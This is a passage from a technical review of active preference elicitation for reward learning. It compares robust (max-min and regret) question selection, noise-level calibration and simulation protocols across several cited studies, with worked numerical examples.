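To choose a question, the computer works out the best recommendation after each possible answer and judges the question by its least helpful answer. For a whole set of questions q fixed in advance, max-min utility solves

max_q min_s max_v min_{w ∈ W(q,s)} wᵀv,

where s is the set of answers and W(q,s) contains the weights compatible with them. The regret version is

min_q max_s min_v max_{w ∈ W(q,s)} max_{v′} wᵀ(v′ − v).

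In the example without errors, comparing A with B guarantees a utility of 0.5, while comparing A with C guarantees only 0.45, the same as choosing C without asking any questions. The full problem is much harder to solve when questions are asked one at a time, so the system chooses each question as if it were the last.

The max-min rule can make questions look worthless. Vayanos and colleagues prove that if the system may recommend any mixture of the items, no set of questions raises the guaranteed utility. An even mixture of A and B is worth 0.5 whatever the weights, so comparing A with B adds nothing to the guarantee. The proof does not extend to regret. An error-free answer to the same question reduces the largest possible regret from 0.5 to zero, which is a reason to prefer the regret rule when mixtures are available.

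### What the error budget covers

A maximin design protects against several response models, but worst-case elicitation has no probabilistic response model. It protects against unknown rewards and against errors of limited total size. Lapses can easily exceed that limit. Suppose the first weight in the example is really 0.2, and a person who isn't paying attention picks A over B. A is worse by 0.6, three times the error budget of 0.2, so the system rules out the true weight. Under the regret rule, it recommends A and calculates a maximum regret of 0.2, but the actual regret is 0.6.

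A probability model can still enter through the choice of Γ. Vayanos and colleagues suggest assuming that the value a person sees in each option varies around its true value with a normal error of standard deviation σ. For K questions, they set

Γ = 2σ√K · erf⁻¹(2p − 1),

where p is the desired probability that the errors stay within the budget, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which gives the percentiles of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, p = 90% and ten questions, Γ is about 0.57.

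This formula treats the errors as if positive and negative ones could cancel, but the budget adds up their sizes. The total therefore grows in proportion to the number of questions, while Γ grows only with its square root. This causes no difficulty with ten questions. But if the options in each question differ in value by about 0.11, errors use up 0.024 of the budget per question on average, and the average total exceeds Γ after about 57 questions, so a longer survey would need a different rule.

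### Regret compared with rival methods

Vayanos and colleagues compared their online method with five others in simulations with 50 random people per dataset. The polyhedral methods of Toubia and colleagues choose questions that shrink the region of possible weights as fast as possible. The ellipsoidal method of Sauré and Vielma is similar but uses Bayesian updates. Bertsimas and O'Hair also plan for the worst case, but limit the number of wrong answers rather than their total size. The table gives averages over datasets and numbers of questions. Guaranteed regret is the most the recommendation could fall short, on a normalised scale.

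| Method | Guaranteed regret, worst person | Guaranteed regret, average person | Average true rank of the recommended item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.72 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.58 | 0.41 | 1.95 |
| Limited number of wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| Random questions | 0.77 | 0.54 | 2.56 |
| Polyhedral | 0.82 | 0.59 | 2.65 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral | 0.83 | 0.62 | 2.66 |

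The min-max method halves the guaranteed regret of random questions for the worst person. When all the questions have to be fixed in advance, the improvement is much smaller, at 0.51 against 0.66. (The paper describes the offline method as halving regret, but its own figures support this only for the online one.)

The worst-case method minimises guaranteed regret, so this comparison favours it. Its lead is narrower in true rank, which depends on what the simulated people actually wanted. In separate simulations with max-min utility, the ellipsoidal method had slightly overtaken it in true rank by the tenth question, with an average of 4.00 against 4.32. Worst-case questions therefore seem most valuable when there are very few of them or when the guarantee itself matters.

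### A test with online workers

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues tested the max-min utility version on real people. They simulated 25 policies for allocating intensive-care beds to COVID-19 patients, using British data from April to mid-July 2020. They described each policy by 16 features, including life-years saved and the chance of survival in each age group.

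Each of 193 online workers answered ten worst-case questions and ten random ones, in either order, with unrelated puzzles in between. The system recommended one policy from each set of answers, using the max-min rule both times so that only the questions differed. The worker then compared the two recommendations, so the design does not require knowing anyone's true utility.

Of the 155 workers who expressed a preference in this final comparison, 94 chose the policy from the worst-case questions and 61 chose the one from the random questions. The difference of 33 workers is 21% of the 155, which is the improvement reported in the paper's abstract. Another 38 workers were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were the same. If the 155 had chosen at random, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

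The result is good evidence that worst-case questions can beat random ones when people answer them, since people may not answer as a simulation assumes. It does not show that worst-case questions beat other active methods. Johnston and colleagues compared them with random questions, which they considered the next best method in the earlier simulations. In those simulations, however, the ellipsoidal method tied with random questions on one of the four measures and beat them on the other three. About half the workers said they worked in healthcare, so the others may have had little basis for their preferences.

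Johnston and colleagues used the budget formula with σ = 0.1 and p = 90%. They could not check this σ without knowing the workers' true utilities, so they chose a larger value than the earlier simulations had used. They also computed the best next question in advance for all of the nearly 30,000 possible sequences of up to nine answers. Participants could then see each question without the delay that made the Gibbs method of Barlas and colleagues impractical for a live session.

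### Fitting the noise level to known rewards

When β is unknown, a system that asks about one feature can learn only the product of β and the weight. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, separate the two with a calibration phase. They tell people what the reward is, for example how many points each colour of tile is worth in a simple navigation game, and ask them to answer questions as if it were their own. Since the reward difference d_i in favour of the chosen option is now known, the fitted noise level is the value of β that maximises

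Σ_i log σ(β d_i).

Ghosal and colleagues used 20 calibration answers for each type of feedback and then only five answers to learn the unknown reward. Even with questions of ideal strength, 20 comparisons give a standard error of about a third of β, which is small enough to detect a threefold error in the default but not a much smaller one. The method also assumes that people are as consistent when they pursue someone else's reward as when they pursue their own.

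A fitted β can partly make up for a response model of the wrong form. In one simulation, demonstrators focused too much on immediate rewards and on the most intense moments. The average regret was 0.37 with the default β = 1 and 0.11 with a fitted β, compared with 0.05 for a system that knew the exact biases. Fitting β gave no improvement for demonstrators who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. A lower β makes every answer less decisive, but it cannot change which reward a biased answer appears to support.

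They also ran a study with seven people, who gave both comparisons and demonstrations. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β clearly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and from an active mixture of both types of feedback (p = 0.0001), but not from comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost without error. The study therefore supports giving each type of feedback its own noise level, but it is much weaker evidence that systems using only preference queries need calibration.

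### Two uses of the noise level

A system uses β first to choose a question and then to interpret the answer. To separate these uses, Ghosal and colleagues simulated active learning with all four combinations of the correct and default β in the two steps. The system could ask for a demonstration, a comparison or an emergency stop, where a person halts the robot partway.

In one case, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, while the default was 1 for all three. Using the correct β to choose questions was particularly important, because the default made comparisons look less informative than they were. In another case, the default was 10 while the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, in the same order. The default system still mostly selected demonstrations, the most reliable type, but it greatly overestimated how reliable the answers were, so using the correct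 β for inference mattered more than using it to choose questions.

The table covers all four combinations for a single comparison, using the earlier example with two equally likely weights, 0.5 and 1.5. It shows the expected increase, in bits, in the score, which is the logarithm of the probability placed on the true weight. When both steps use the correct β, this increase is the ordinary expected information gain.

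| β used to choose the question | β used to interpret the answer | True β is 3, default is 1 | True β is 1, default is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correct | Default | 0.042 | 0.000 |
| Default | Correct | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| Default | Default | 0.002 | −0.091 |

The low default is clearly safer for interpreting answers, since it keeps more than half of the information while the high default loses all of it. But the high default is better for choosing questions, because a system that underestimates β asks questions that are too easy. Using the high default in both steps gives the worst result, a negative score, which means that the system would on average do better to ignore the answer.

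### When a low noise level is safer

Ghosal and colleagues advise anyone who cannot estimate β accurately to err on the low side. They support this with three propositions, all about interpreting answers the system already has. One shows that the posterior becomes more concentrated as the assumed β approaches infinity. Another concerns errors, since a single error can almost rule out the true reward when the assumed β is high. If a person picks an option that is worse by 1, the probability of that answer under the true reward is 27% when the assumed β is 1, 5% when it is 3, and 0.005% when it is 10.

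The remaining proposition is meant to show that a low β does no harm even if the person never errs. It states that the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β. But the proof shows only that the person's choices are the best ones under the true reward, and a different reward may make those same choices more probable.

Suppose the true weights of two features are 0.6 and 0.8 and, as in the paper's simulations, the system considers only weight vectors of length 1. A person who never errs answers ten questions. Nine compare an extra unit of the first feature with nothing, and the person picks the extra unit each time. In the tenth, the person chooses between one unit of the first feature and one unit of the second, and picks the second. With an assumed β of 10, the maximum-likelihood weights are about 0.51 and 0.86, close to the true ones. With an assumed β of 1, they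 are about 0.95 and 0.33, which gives the first feature more weight even though the person chose the second over it. At a low β, the nine answers in favour of the first feature outweigh the one clear answer about the trade-off. A balanced set of questions would limit this distortion, but an active system may not ask one.

An informative prior can also cause trouble when β is wrong. Suppose 90% of people like a feature, and a system whose prior matches this asks each person five questions, each answered correctly 73% of the time. With the correct β, the system infers the wrong sign for 5.9% of people. Overestimating β threefold raises this to 12.4%, and underestimating it threefold raises it to 10%. With the underestimate, no set of five answers can overturn the prior, so the system is wrong about everyone who dislikes the feature. Underestimating β is therefore only slightly better than overestimating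 it here, and it loses this advantage if the prior is too confident.

The effect of underestimating β also depends on how success is measured. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it hardly affected regret but increased the squared error of the weights. The larger error is harmless for a robot that only has to find the best path, but not for a system that compares the learned reward with some outside cost.

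### Choosing whom to ask

If people differ in their noise levels, a system can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) draw each question at random and send it to the person whose answer should most reduce the expected error of the reward estimate. They find that the person chosen is often comparatively inconsistent, because someone who never errs reveals which option is better but not by how much, while occasional errors indicate that the options are close.

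The one-weight example shows the same effect. At a strength of 2.4, an answer from a less consistent person (β = 1) provides 11 times as much information about the weight as one from a more consistent person (β = 3). At a strength of 0.8, the more consistent person's answer provides 3.2 times as much as the other's. The less consistent person is the better choice at 2.4 only if the goal is to learn the size of the weight. If the goal is just to learn which option is better, the more consistent person is the better choice at either strength.

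Barnett and colleagues assume that the system knows each person's noise level. Under that assumption, they prove that the estimate converges to the true reward as the number of random questions grows. If the system uses β = 3 for everyone when everyone's β is 1, the estimated weight in the example converges to a third of its true value.

### Learning the reward and the noise level together

A system can also learn relative noise levels from ordinary questions, without calibration, provided that several people with the same preferences answer some of the same ones. If two people share the same reward and answer the same question many times, the ratio of their log-odds equals the ratio of their noise levels, whatever the reward is. For example, if one picks A in 73% of cases and the other in 95%, the second has a β about three times as high.

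For a single person and a single feature, comparisons depend only on the product of β and the weight, which limits what the system can learn about the weight. Suppose β is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and the weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. In half of the cases the product is 1.5, which could mean a noisy person with a large weight or a consistent person with a small one. Even unlimited comparisons would leave these two equally likely, so the system can learn at most half of the one bit needed to determine the weight. Learning the rest requires a different kind of evidence, such as calibration answers.

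The limit matters less with several features, since decisions usually depend on the ratios between weights. A system can then leave the length of the weight vector free to absorb β and infer both from the same answers. This also avoids the distortion in the example with weights 0.6 and 0.8, which arose from fixing both β and the length. Freeing the length does not help with lapses or attention, which change the shape of the response model and need their own parameters, like those Du and colleagues added for a judge's bias.

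### Questions about what earlier teaching missed

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for robots that have learned a reward from demonstrations. Before choosing questions, the method diagnoses which features of the task the demonstrations taught poorly. For example, someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The demonstrations then give little information about how much distance from people matters, and that information may be wrong.

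Merker and colleagues use an existing method to sort features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones, based on how much each feature varies in the demonstrations and a language model's judgment of which features are irrelevant. They then build a new prior for the weights that keeps what the demonstrations revealed about well-taught features, is flat for neglected ones, and is concentrated near zero for irrelevant ones. Comparisons chosen by expected information gain under this prior automatically focus on the neglected features.

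In simulations, the new prior raised the reward of the robot's chosen trajectories by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with a standard active method. The largest gain was 31%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the prior also significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions. The researchers gave the system the correct list of neglected features, so this study tested the questions but not the diagnosis of which features were neglected.

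This method addresses uncertainty about the reward, not about how people answer. A flat prior on a neglected weight does nothing to protect against lapses or a wrong overall noise level. The response model does have a separate noise level for each feature, so that

P(A over B) = σ(Σ_l β_l w_l x_l),

where x_l is the difference between the options on feature l. But Merker and colleagues set these values by assumption. Normally they are all equal. When the robot explains which features it is unsure about and asks the person to focus on them, it sets β_l to zero for all the others.

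People may not follow that instruction exactly. Suppose one path stays further from a person but passes closer to the laptop, and the two differences matter equally. Someone who still considers the laptop picks each path half the time. The robot assumes only the distance to the person counted, so it concludes that this distance does not matter. Repeating the question makes the robot more confident in this wrong conclusion.

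Some participants in the study found the instruction hard to follow. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features personally. On average, however, the explanations significantly improved the learned reward and made the questions easier to answer. In the simulations, simulated people followed the instruction perfectly, but when only one feature had been neglected, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest gradually widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but leave open when and by how much.

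## Testing a robust design and counting its price in queries

Most of these methods have been tested mainly under their own assumptions. A designer choosing between them needs to know how many questions each would need if people's answers didn't follow its assumed model. Simulation can estimate this number before anyone answers a question.

### Simulating the answers

The designer first lists the kinds of people to simulate, which should cover every response model under consideration, some combinations of those models, and at least one model that none of the designs allows for. The next step is to simulate people of each kind, generate their answers to each design's queries, and fit each design's answers separately with the same estimator. Every design should be tested on the same simulated people, so that none has an easier sample.

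After every few questions, the computer measures the fitted reward's error on held-out comparisons. The best result to report is the number of questions needed to bring this error below a fixed target. The error after a fixed number of questions is harder to interpret, because a 20% lower error may be equivalent to five extra questions or five hundred.

The measure of error should match how the reward will be used. Zhao and Jun, for example, set aside 1,000 prompts, generated eight responses to each, and checked whether using the learned reward to pick among them gave good responses. Two other reward models scored the picks, so the test depends on how well those models represent people's preferences.

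In the one-weight example, formulas can replace the simulation. The table gives the efficiency of four designs and, in brackets, the approximate number of answers needed for a standard error of 0.1. The true weight is 1, and the estimator uses the correct response model, including the lapse rate.

| Design | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 1, 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best question for each case | 100% (230) | 100% (230) | 100% (370) |
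| All at x = 2.4 | 100% (230) | 9% (2,600) | 92% (400) |
| All at x = 0.8 | 31% (730) | 100% (230) | 40% (930) |
| All at x = 1.32 (maximin for β = 1 and 3) | 66% (350) | 66% (350) | 79% (470) |
| Random strengths from 0 to 5 | 64% (360) | 25% (910) | 50% (740) |

If β is 1, the maximin question needs about 120 more answers than the question a designer who knew β would choose. It needs about 2,250 fewer answers than x = 2.4 if β is 3. It also does well with lapses, even though it was chosen without considering them.

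The ranking changes if the estimator ignores the lapses. None of the designs then reaches an error of 0.1, even with unlimited answers. The estimated weight remains 11% too low at x = 0.8, 13% too low at x = 1.32 and 19% too low at x = 2.4. Random questions do worst, at 27% too low, because many of them are strong. The designer should report such cases as "target not reached" and exclude them from any average.

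### What random questions are worth

Random questions are the usual baseline, but their efficiency depends on the pool they come from. In the next table, only the range of strengths in the pool varies.

| Strengths in the pool | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 1, 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 45% | 58% | 53% |
| 0 to 5 | 64% | 25% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | 37% | 12% | 25% |

If β is 3, random questions from the narrowest pool require only 1.1 times as many answers as questions at x = 1.32, while those from the widest pool require more than five times as many. A study can therefore make any selection rule look impressive by filling the pool with questions that are too easy. Designers should draw the baseline from questions they would realistically ask and describe that pool when they report the result.

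Pools of questions for language models often contain few useless ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection at equal budgets in online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It examines when active selection helps if the candidate responses come from the current model and are already varied and relevant. In the Chatbot Arena test by Du and colleagues, random questions came within a fraction of a percentage point of the best design's accuracy.

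### Separating the questions from the estimator

A new method often changes both the questions and the estimator. Suppose an old method uses questions with x = 2.4 and an estimator that omits lapses, while a new one uses questions with x = 1.32 and an estimator that includes them. People have β = 1 and lapse 10% of the time. The table shows the approximate root-mean-square error after 400 answers for all four combinations of question and estimator.

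| Question | Estimator ignores lapses | Estimator includes lapses |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| x = 1.32 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The new question helps only if the analyst keeps the wrong estimator, which omits lapses. Once the estimator includes lapses, the old question does slightly better. Someone who tested only the two complete systems would see the error fall from 0.20 to 0.11 and might wrongly attribute part of that drop to the new question.

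Few studies report all four combinations, and the preference experiment by Barlas and colleagues lacked one. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) first compares complete systems, each with its usual selection rule. It then replaces its own system's active selection with random selection and leaves the rest unchanged. In a further test, it gives its selection rule to all the rival systems, so that only the type of feedback differs.

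### When active selection loses its advantage

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested selection rules on simulated people who violate the usual assumptions. They were motivated by moral questions, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. In an earlier study of such questions, many participants weighted the patients' features differently from one daily session to the next. When participants saw certain comparisons again, they departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time.

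Keswani and colleagues compared random questions with two active rules, one that picks the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate and one that picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. They fitted the same type of linear model in every case, so differences in accuracy come from the questions alone. They simulated people who each answered up to 50 questions, and measured accuracy on 1,000 other comparisons.

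| How the simulated people differed from the model | Active selection compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Errors in single answers, mostly near ties | Information gain stayed ahead even with high noise; the near-tie rule lost its advantage |
| Weights varied from question to question | No advantage at almost any level of variation |
| Weights changed once, with 5 features | Information gain often recovered and moved ahead, fastest after an early change |
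| Weights changed after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | Both rules often did the same or worse |
| People followed if-then rules | Same or worse with few features; information gain slightly ahead with many |
| People used interactions or features missing from the model | The advantage shrank as more were missing |

The contrast between the first two rows makes sense because a question's strength affects errors differently in each. In the first row, stronger questions bring fewer errors, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so the active rules' predictions are roughly right. In the second, the person draws new weights for every question, so the error in the reward difference grows with the question's strength. With a single feature, the person would be equally likely to choose the better option at every strength, and no selection rule could find a more informative question.

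After a late change in the weights, active selection has a further disadvantage because it keeps choosing questions based on answers that no longer apply. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more influence, which requires knowing that preferences may drift. Their results come entirely from simulation, and some of the simulated changes were drastic, such as replacing all the weights at once. The results show which conditions to test for, but not how often those conditions occur among real people.

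### Two comparisons from autumn 2026

The rule with the highest information gain can also fail when the response model is nearly right. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated people choosing between settings of an assistive robot. The system doesn't know how a setting will affect a person's body, so it has to learn this as well as the reward. Each question requires the person to try a new setting, which Park and Collins assume takes two minutes.

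The study compared random questions, mutual information (also called expected information gain) and its own rule, Boundary Lookahead. This rule collects a set of settings that the person might find about as good as the current one. For each possible question, it then predicts how much the answer would reduce uncertainty across the whole set. All three rules used the same learning models.

With eight outcomes to learn about, reaching a 10% error in predicted preferences took 958 queries with random questions, 563 with mutual information, and 413 with Boundary Lookahead. Boundary Lookahead took about 18 fewer hours of a person's time than random questions. These counts depend heavily on the test comparisons, which gave equal weight to several levels of difficulty. Without the hardest comparisons, Boundary Lookahead reached the same target after about 50 queries.

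Mutual information did worse than random questions both when the comparisons were easiest and when there were the most outcomes to learn about. Park and Collins suggest that it selects questions in regions where the model has little data and its predictions disagree, even if those regions matter little elsewhere. Boundary Lookahead kept its advantage in both cases.

This is robustness to the number of outcomes and the difficulty of the comparisons, not to a wrong response model. The simulated people made errors near ties but almost never on large differences, so the simulation had no lapses. Park and Collins also tried reward functions of a different shape from the one their system assumed, and the preference error stayed between 6.4% and 7.7% after 1,000 queries. But they ran that test only with Boundary Lookahead, so it can't show that the other rules would have degraded more.

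In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) followed more of the protocol. They combined six ways of choosing pairs with two estimators and tested every combination on the same 50 simulated problems. Each problem was to rank 5 to 25 items, such as student essays. The answers came from a model with normally distributed errors, but the better estimator assumed Bradley–Terry, so its response model was slightly wrong.

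The best rule depended on the noise level and on what the designer wanted to learn. Up to moderate noise, choosing the pair whose order was most uncertain gave the most accurate rankings. At the highest noise level, a one-step-lookahead rule designed to separate the items' estimated scores ranked the items more accurately, but the uncertainty rule still gave better estimates of how uncertain each item's rank was.

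Jayasinghe and colleagues also replaced some answers with coin tosses, which is the same as adding lapses. With ten items, 100 comparisons and moderate noise, the uncertainty rule put about 2 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, both with no random answers and with 30% random answers. They propose mixing in coin tosses to reduce the number of human judgments, but coin tosses add no information, so asking fewer questions would reduce it just as much. Ranking items that lie far apart is also an easy test. By contrast, in the one-weight example, a 30% lapse rate cuts the information in the best question by 71%, even when the analyst knows the rate.

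At the highest noise level, random answers removed the separation rule's advantage. When 20% of answers were random, the uncertainty rule still kept the ranking error to 10% of pairs, but the separation rule did not. A comparison without random answers would not have shown this.

### Signs of failure in use

When real people answer the questions, the designer no longer knows the true reward and has to judge the design by its predictions. The clearest warning sign is a posterior that keeps shrinking while predictions on randomly drawn questions stop improving.

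This would happen in the earlier example, where ignoring lapses turned two equal weights into 0.89 and 0.29. The plain logit model fits those answers perfectly, and more such answers would reduce the uncertainty in its estimates. Random questions would include trade-offs, such as one unit of the first feature against two of the second. For that question, the model predicts that people choose the second option 42% of the time, but they choose it 71% of the time. Over 20 such questions, that is about 14 choices instead of the predicted 8 or 9, which is enough to suggest that the model is wrong.

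Other signs require no random questions:

- People make errors on very easy questions. If the model assumes β = 1 and a weight of 1, even two errors at x = 10 in a survey point to lapses or a much smaller weight.
- Weak and strong questions lead to different estimates of the same weight.
- Early answers no longer fit the estimate from later ones, which suggests that preferences have drifted.
- People change their answers to repeated questions more often than the model predicts.

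Reliability measures based on the model's own uncertainty are a poor substitute for these checks. Jayasinghe and colleagues propose one that compares the spread of the estimated scores with their posterior variance. It rose with accuracy in their simulations, where the response model was nearly right, but a posterior can also shrink around wrong estimates. They also cite Bramley's warning that adaptive pairing inflates an older reliability measure.

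### How many questions to reserve

None of these studies measured how many questions to reserve for a random check. The closest evidence comes from Jayasinghe and colleagues, who picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the pairs at random so that every pair had a chance of being asked. This hardly affected the accuracy of the final rankings. A reserve of about 10% therefore seems a reasonable default for surveys with several hundred answers.

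The system should record its prediction before seeing each answer, then learn from the answer. In the one-weight example, suppose that a tenth of the questions are check questions with random strengths from 0 to 5, and the rest have x = 1.32. Matching the precision of a design without check questions then takes almost no extra questions when β = 1, but 4% more with lapses and 7% more when β = 3. Discarding the check answers would raise the increase to 11% in every case. If a fifth of the questions are check questions, the increase is at most 14% if their answers are reused and 25% if they are discarded.

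If the design is badly wrong, the check can even reduce the number of questions needed. When β is 3 and the designer asks only x = 2.4, making a tenth of the questions random reduces the total by about 15%.

A small reserve detects only large failures. If the model should predict 83% of answers correctly, the observed share of correct predictions has a standard error of 12 percentage points after ten check answers and 4 points after a hundred. Someone who answers 100 questions provides only ten check answers, so the designer has to pool check answers across people. For a session of only ten questions, it makes more sense to test the design in a separate pilot.

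Overall accuracy can also hide an error in the response model. Suppose an analyst ignores a 10% lapse rate and fits the model to answers to questions of strength x = 2.4. For random questions with strengths from 0 to 5, the model predicts that people will choose the better option 83.3% of the time, close to the true rate of 82.6%. But for strengths from 4 to 5, it predicts an error rate of 2.6% when the true rate is 6%. The designer should therefore compare predictions with answers separately for weak and strong questions.
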